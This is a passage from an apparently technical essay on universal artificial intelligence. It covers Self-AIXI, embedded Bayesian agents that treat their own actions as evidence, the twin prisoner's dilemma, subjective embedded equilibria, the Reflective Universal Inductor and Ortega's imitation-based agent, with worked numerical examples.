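The other assumption concerns actions that the agent doesn't take. Suppose an agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting there gives a reward of 0.1 per step, climbing up and waiting at the top each give 0, and sliding down gives 1. With a discount factor of 0.5, the best policy is to climb and slide forever.

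Suppose Self-AIXI knows all this, but $\zeta$ predicts that it will always rest at the bottom and that at the top it will slide with probability only 0.1 per step. Resting is then worth 0.2 and climbing 0.1, so the agent rests. If it reached the top, it would slide immediately, and $\zeta$ would learn from this. But it never climbs, because it underestimates how likely it would be to slide.

A condition called "sensibly off-policy" excludes such cases. It limits the shortfall after an action, which is the best achievable value minus the value the self-model expects. On average, the shortfall after the worst action must stay below $1/\gamma$ times the shortfall after the action the agent is expected to take. In the example, the shortfalls are 1.13 and 0.47, and their ratio of about 2.4 exceeds the limit of 2.

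Meulemans and colleagues describe finding classes that satisfy this condition as an open problem. They show that mixtures of Solomonoff's type violate it, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover the universal prior. They avoid the condition by letting the agent plan $k$ steps ahead before it relies on the self-model, with $k$ growing without limit. On the slide, two steps are enough, because climbing is then worth 0.55. But a growing planning horizon brings back much of the search that self-prediction was meant to avoid.

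Self-AIXI also treats its policy and its environment as independent, so its own actions give it evidence about its policy but not about its environment. Wyeth and Hutter show that under this assumption its beliefs about the environment are essentially the same as AIXI's.

### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues drop this independence assumption. Each of their hypotheses is a universe $\lambda$, which describes the agent and its environment together. It gives a probability for the agent's next action, $\lambda(a_t \mid h_t)$, as well as for the next percept. The environment may contain other agents, including some that predict this one.

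An embedded Bayesian agent has a mixture $\rho$ (rho) over universes, in which each universe $\lambda$ has a weight $w(\lambda)$. Like joint AIXI, it updates these weights on both its actions and its percepts. Some embedded Bayesian agents plan with $\rho$ over an unlimited future, as joint AIXI does with its own mixture. Others look a few steps ahead and then rely on their self-model, as Self-AIXI does. $\rho$ must give every action a positive probability, because its predictions for an action with zero probability would be undefined.

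If $\rho$ assigns positive weight to the true universe, its predictions converge to the truth, by the same theorem as for AIXI. But the true universe now includes the agent's policy, which depends on the agent's prior, so changing the prior also changes what the agent has to predict.

An agent's action gives it information about the environment when it believes that something in the environment resembles it. Meulemans and colleagues call this resemblance functional similarity and give two common causes. Agents may share an origin, like AI systems built from one base model or organisms with common genes, or they may have found similar solutions to similar problems.

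They measure functional similarity by comparing a universe's weight with the weight it would have if its policy $\pi$ and environment $\nu$ were independent:

$$S(\lambda) = \log_2 \frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\, w(\nu)}$$

For example, suppose that two players can each be a cooperator or a defector, and the agent considers it likely that they are of the same type:

| Agent | Other player | Prior weight | Weight if independent | Similarity in bits |
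|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Defector | Defector | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Cooperator | Defector | 0.1 | 0.25 | −1.32 |
| Defector | Cooperator | 0.1 | 0.25 | −1.32 |

The average over the prior is about 0.28 bits. This is the mutual information between policy and environment, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. If the similarity is zero in every universe, the embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

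Such beliefs can speed up learning. The bound on total prediction error is $\log_2(1/w(\lambda))$ bits, which is 1.32 bits when both players are cooperators. An agent that treated the players' types as independent would have a bound of 2 bits. If the players are of different types, the bound rises to 3.32 bits, because the agent expected them to be alike. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, averaged over the agent's own prior, the linked beliefs never predict worse than the independent ones. This helps in practice only if the prior is roughly right about how often agents resemble each other.

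### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator 0.

Let $p$ be the probability that the other player makes the same move as the agent, whichever move that is. An agent that treats its action as evidence expects

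$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Cooperate:} \quad & 0.6\,p \\
\text{Defect:} \quad & 0.2\,p + 1 \times (1-p) = 1 - 0.8\,p
\end{aligned}$$

Cooperating is better when $1.4\,p > 1$, or when $p$ is above 5/7 (about 0.71). Against a perfect copy, $p$ is 1, so cooperating is worth 0.6 and defecting 0.2. With the prior in the table, $p$ is 0.8, so the agent expects 0.48 from cooperating and 0.36 from defecting, and it cooperates. If the two matching universes had weights of 0.35 each, $p$ would be 0.7. The agent would then expect 0.42 from cooperating and 0.44 from defecting, and it would defect.

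An agent that reasons causally always defects. If the other player cooperates with a fixed probability $r$, cooperating is worth $0.6\,r$ and defecting is worth $0.2 + 0.8\,r$, so defecting is better by at least 0.2 for any $r$. The agent defects even when it is certain that the other player is a copy of itself, because it holds $r$ fixed while comparing its own moves.

In Meulemans and colleagues' model of the game, the two players choose independently within each universe, given the history. Their moves are linked only because the agent doesn't know which universe it is in and treats its own move as a clue. Meulemans and colleagues don't claim that one player's move affects the other's.

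### How two copies come to cooperate

The agents don't need to know that they are copies. In another example from Meulemans and colleagues, two identical agents play the game repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent initially believes that, with probability $\alpha$, the other follows the same deterministic policy as itself, and that otherwise the other's policy is drawn independently from the same prior over policies.

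With these rewards, an agent cooperates once it assigns a probability above one half to the other agent being a copy of itself. Both agents run the same program and break ties in the same way, so they always make the same move. These matches increase the weight of the copy hypothesis, because copies are certain to match, while independent policies match only by coincidence.

Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy defects $k$ times in a row against a player who also defects. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the weight of the copy hypothesis is $\alpha/(\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k)$. For example, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and some assumed values of $m_k$:

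| Rounds of mutual defection | $m_k$ | Weight of copy hypothesis | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.51 | Cooperate |

From the fourth round on, both agents cooperate forever. But if policies that always defect against a defector have a prior weight of at least 0.25, $m_k$ never falls below 0.25, and the probability of the copy hypothesis never exceeds one half. The agents then defect forever, even though they are copies.

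The outcome thus depends on the prior, and Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior favouring simpler universes makes $\alpha$ large. A universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. If each agent needs 200 bits, the universe with identical agents has about $2^{200}$ times the prior weight of a universe with two particular different agents.

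This comparison overstates the initial advantage, because the second agent can differ from the first in many ways. The universes where it differs may together have as much weight as those where it is a copy. Most of the advantage appears only when the second agent keeps making moves that few other policies would make.

Meulemans and colleagues also prove that under a Solomonoff prior over universes, the mutual information between the agent and its environment is always positive. Some universes in the class have an arbitrarily high degree of similarity. An agent with a universal prior therefore can't treat its own actions as completely uninformative about the world. However, the mutual information may be very small, and the theorem doesn't establish that $p$ exceeds 0.71 in any particular game.

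### Equilibria that rest on untested beliefs

Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player could gain by defecting. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a new kind of equilibrium. In an $\varepsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium, two conditions hold for every agent:

- Its policy is a best response to its own mixture over universes, and it treats its actions as evidence.
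- The probabilities that this mixture gives to future histories differ from the true ones by at most $\varepsilon$.

Their main convergence theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which the agents know their own rewards and see each other's moves. If every agent's mixture assigns positive weight to the true universe and positive probability to every action, for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a time after which the agents play such an equilibrium with probability above $1-\varepsilon$. The argument resembles Kalai and Lehrer's for ordinary Bayesian players.

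The second condition applies only to beliefs about what actually happens. When both twins always cooperate, neither finds out what would have happened if it had defected. Suppose an agent's mixture gives mutual cooperation the probability $1-\varepsilon$ and mutual defection $\varepsilon$. The agent then believes that, given that it defects, the other player is certain to defect too, however small $\varepsilon$ is. This belief gives the agent a reason to cooperate, so the agent never tests it.

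Cooperation between the twins is also fragile. Under the copy hypothesis, both follow the same deterministic policy in the repeated game, so the hypothesis assigns zero probability to the two acting differently after the same history. If a fault made one defect while the other cooperated, the hypothesis would lose all its weight at once, and both agents would then defect forever.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents must also learn what the rewards are, every combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some choice of beliefs. Each agent only has to believe, as AIXI does with a dogmatic prior, that any deviation from its policy would be disastrous. In this setting, convergence guarantees accurate predictions but not good results. Meulemans and colleagues recommend more exploration and leave open how to adapt Thompson sampling to agents with linked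 beliefs.

A stricter concept, the embedded equilibrium, removes some of this freedom. It evaluates every deviation using one commonly known distribution over the universes possible given how the agents are related. This distribution might come from kinship or from a designer who trains an agent against itself. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with the same mixture come close to an embedded equilibrium in repeated games. Mutual cooperation between twins is an embedded equilibrium if the distribution contains only universes in which both make the same move.

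Ordinary Bayesian agents can also cooperate, but for a different reason. In another example, each agent's hypotheses include an environment in which the other player's move copies its own. If both agents give that environment enough prior weight, they end up cooperating because each believes that its move causes the other's. They predict correctly and earn the same rewards as the embedded agents, but their causal beliefs are wrong.

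Meulemans and colleagues find it hard to justify a high weight for the copying environment, whereas simplicity supports a high weight for identical agents. But "the other player's move equals mine" is also a very short program, so AIXI's universal prior would give it considerable weight too, unless the designers excluded it because they knew the rules of the game. A universal agent could therefore cooperate with its twin without self-prediction.

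### The Reflective Universal Inductor

The convergence theorem requires a class of universes that includes those containing embedded Bayesian agents. Programs without an oracle don't suffice, because these agents are incomputable for the same reasons as AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues give two solutions. The first extends the existing reflective-oracle construction to whole universes, and the second uses a new device, the Reflective Universal Inductor.

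The inductor is a universal mixture $\rho$ over programs that can query $\rho$. Each query tests whether $\rho(b \mid h)$ is greater than $p$, for a history $h$, a bit $b$ and a number $p$. If the two are equal, the answer may be random, as with a reflective oracle. A program can find any prediction of $\rho$ to within about a thousandth in ten queries by halving the range of possible values each time.

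A program in the class can therefore contain an agent that uses $\rho$ as its model of the world, or several such agents that predict each other with the same $\rho$. The definition is circular because the answers depend on the mixture, which depends on what the programs do with the answers. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent solution exists for every universal prior that a program can approximate from below, but they don't know whether it is unique.

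The two devices differ in several ways:

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective Universal Inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the questions | The output of any program with access to the oracle | The predictions of the universal mixture |
| Missing probability | The oracle assigns it to possible outputs | It stays missing |
| Agents' priors | May differ | Must be the same |
| Questions per output bit | No limit | A limit that the program computes in advance |
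| Planning | Unlimited horizon | A finite number of steps |

When a program may fail to print anything, a reflective oracle can divide the missing probability between the possible outputs in a way unrelated to simplicity. In the inductor's mixture, each program contributes only the probability of what it prints, multiplied by the program's weight, as in Solomonoff's original prior.

The limit on questions is there for the existence proof. Before writing each bit, a program must calculate, without asking any questions, how many it may ask. An agent can still increase its planning horizon and accuracy over time. Meulemans and colleagues show that agents whose planning improves without bound in this way converge to approximate subjective equilibria.

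Wyeth and colleagues found it hard to justify the assumption that real agents share one reflective oracle. The inductor requires even more agreement, because its users must also share a prior. But it corresponds more closely to machine learning, where an agent consults a single trained predictor rather than querying the output of arbitrary programs.

### One's own actions as interventions

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, starts from nearly the same hypotheses and reaches the opposite conclusion about actions. His agent also has a universal mixture over programs that generate complete histories of actions and percepts. But it never counts its own actions as evidence. After $t$ steps, a program $\lambda$ has the weight

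$$w(\lambda \mid h_{t+1}) \propto w(\lambda) \prod_{k=1}^{t} \lambda(e_k \mid h_k, a_k)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. As in AIXI, only percepts change the weights. This is the causal rule that Meulemans and colleagues considered and rejected. Wyeth and Hutter had described a mixture with the same kind of update in their aside on joint AIXI.

Ortega argues that an agent that ignores this distinction draws the wrong conclusions from watching others. Suppose an agent has many times watched an expert who knew where a prize was open one of two doors and find it. The agent doesn't know where the prize is, and considers two programs equally likely. In one, the prize is on the left and the player opens the left door, and in the other, the prize is on the right and the player opens the right door.

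If the agent opens the left door and treats its own action as evidence, it becomes certain that the prize is on the left. Under Ortega's rule, the probability correctly stays at one half. An observer can treat the expert's choice of door as evidence because the expert knows where the prize is, but the agent chose without that knowledge.

An evidential agent can correct this mistake if its class contains universes in which its choice is unrelated to the prize, because each empty room shifts weight towards those universes. But in the twin's dilemma the correlation is real, since the same program produces both moves, and the agent's predictions keep coming true. Neither example settles the central dispute between evidential and causal decision theory, which is whether a real correlation is a reason to act when the action doesn't cause the other player's move.

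### Imitation in place of reward

Ortega's agent draws one program at random according to the current weights and does what that program would do next in the agent's position, rather than choosing its actions by maximising reward. The method resembles Thompson sampling, except that the agent draws a policy along with the environment and follows it instead of looking for the best policy.

With the prior over cooperators and defectors in the earlier table, this agent cooperates in the first round with probability 0.5. Suppose it defects and sees the other player cooperate. This percept fits the universe with two cooperators, which has a weight of 0.4, and the one in which only the other player cooperates, which has a weight of 0.1. Their weights become 0.8 and 0.2, so the agent learns to behave like the other player, cooperating in the next round with probability 0.8.

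An embedded Bayesian agent with the same history would also treat its own defection as evidence. This would leave only the universe in which it is a defector and the other agent is a cooperator, so it would expect to keep defecting.

Ortega's main theorem concerns a setting in which a rule called the gate determines whether the world shows the agent the next part of a pattern or the agent writes it. If what the world would have written on the agent's turns follows a computable rule, the total divergence between that continuation and the agent's behaviour is finite. Large deviations therefore happen only finitely many times, and if the computable rule is deterministic, the expected number of mismatches is finite.

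The theorem guarantees that the agent learns to act as its teacher would, but not that it collects much reward. It would learn the teacher's bad habits as reliably as the good ones. Ortega regards rewards as one kind of observation, alongside demonstrations, language and feedback. He shows that a teacher can convey any computable behaviour, including reward maximisation. The agent's designers therefore need suitable demonstrations instead of the suitable reward that AIXI requires.

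In the twin's dilemma, Ortega's agent cooperates if it has learned a pattern of cooperation. An agent that used his rule for beliefs but maximised reward would defect. If it thought the other player was equally likely to cooperate or defect, it would expect a reward of 0.3 from cooperating and 0.6 from defecting.

### The comparison with language models

Meulemans and colleagues propose their embedded agent as an idealised model of agents built on language models, since both predict actions and observations in a single sequence. They note that developers usually use the pretrained predictor only to initialise a policy, which they then train by model-free reinforcement learning. Such training improves the policy on past data, which works if the environment stays the same, but other agents change as they learn. Meulemans and colleagues would use the predictor to anticipate these changes, including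 how the other agents will react to what they expect the agent to do.

This comparison is also one of the two stated reasons for choosing evidential reasoning. A trained sequence model estimates the probability of the next observation given everything before it, including the agent's own actions, and has no simple way to mark an action as an intervention. The other reason is that evidential reasoning makes new forms of cooperation possible.

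Both reasons concern convenience or benefit, and neither answers the causal objection. According to Ortega, a characteristic error in learning from other people's behaviour is to predict from observed actions as if one had chosen them oneself. A model trained on records of experts might predict an expert's results for an action that it chose without knowing what the expert knew, as in the example with the two doors. An agent that also learns from the consequences of its own actions could discover the difference, but sometimes only after a serious mistake.
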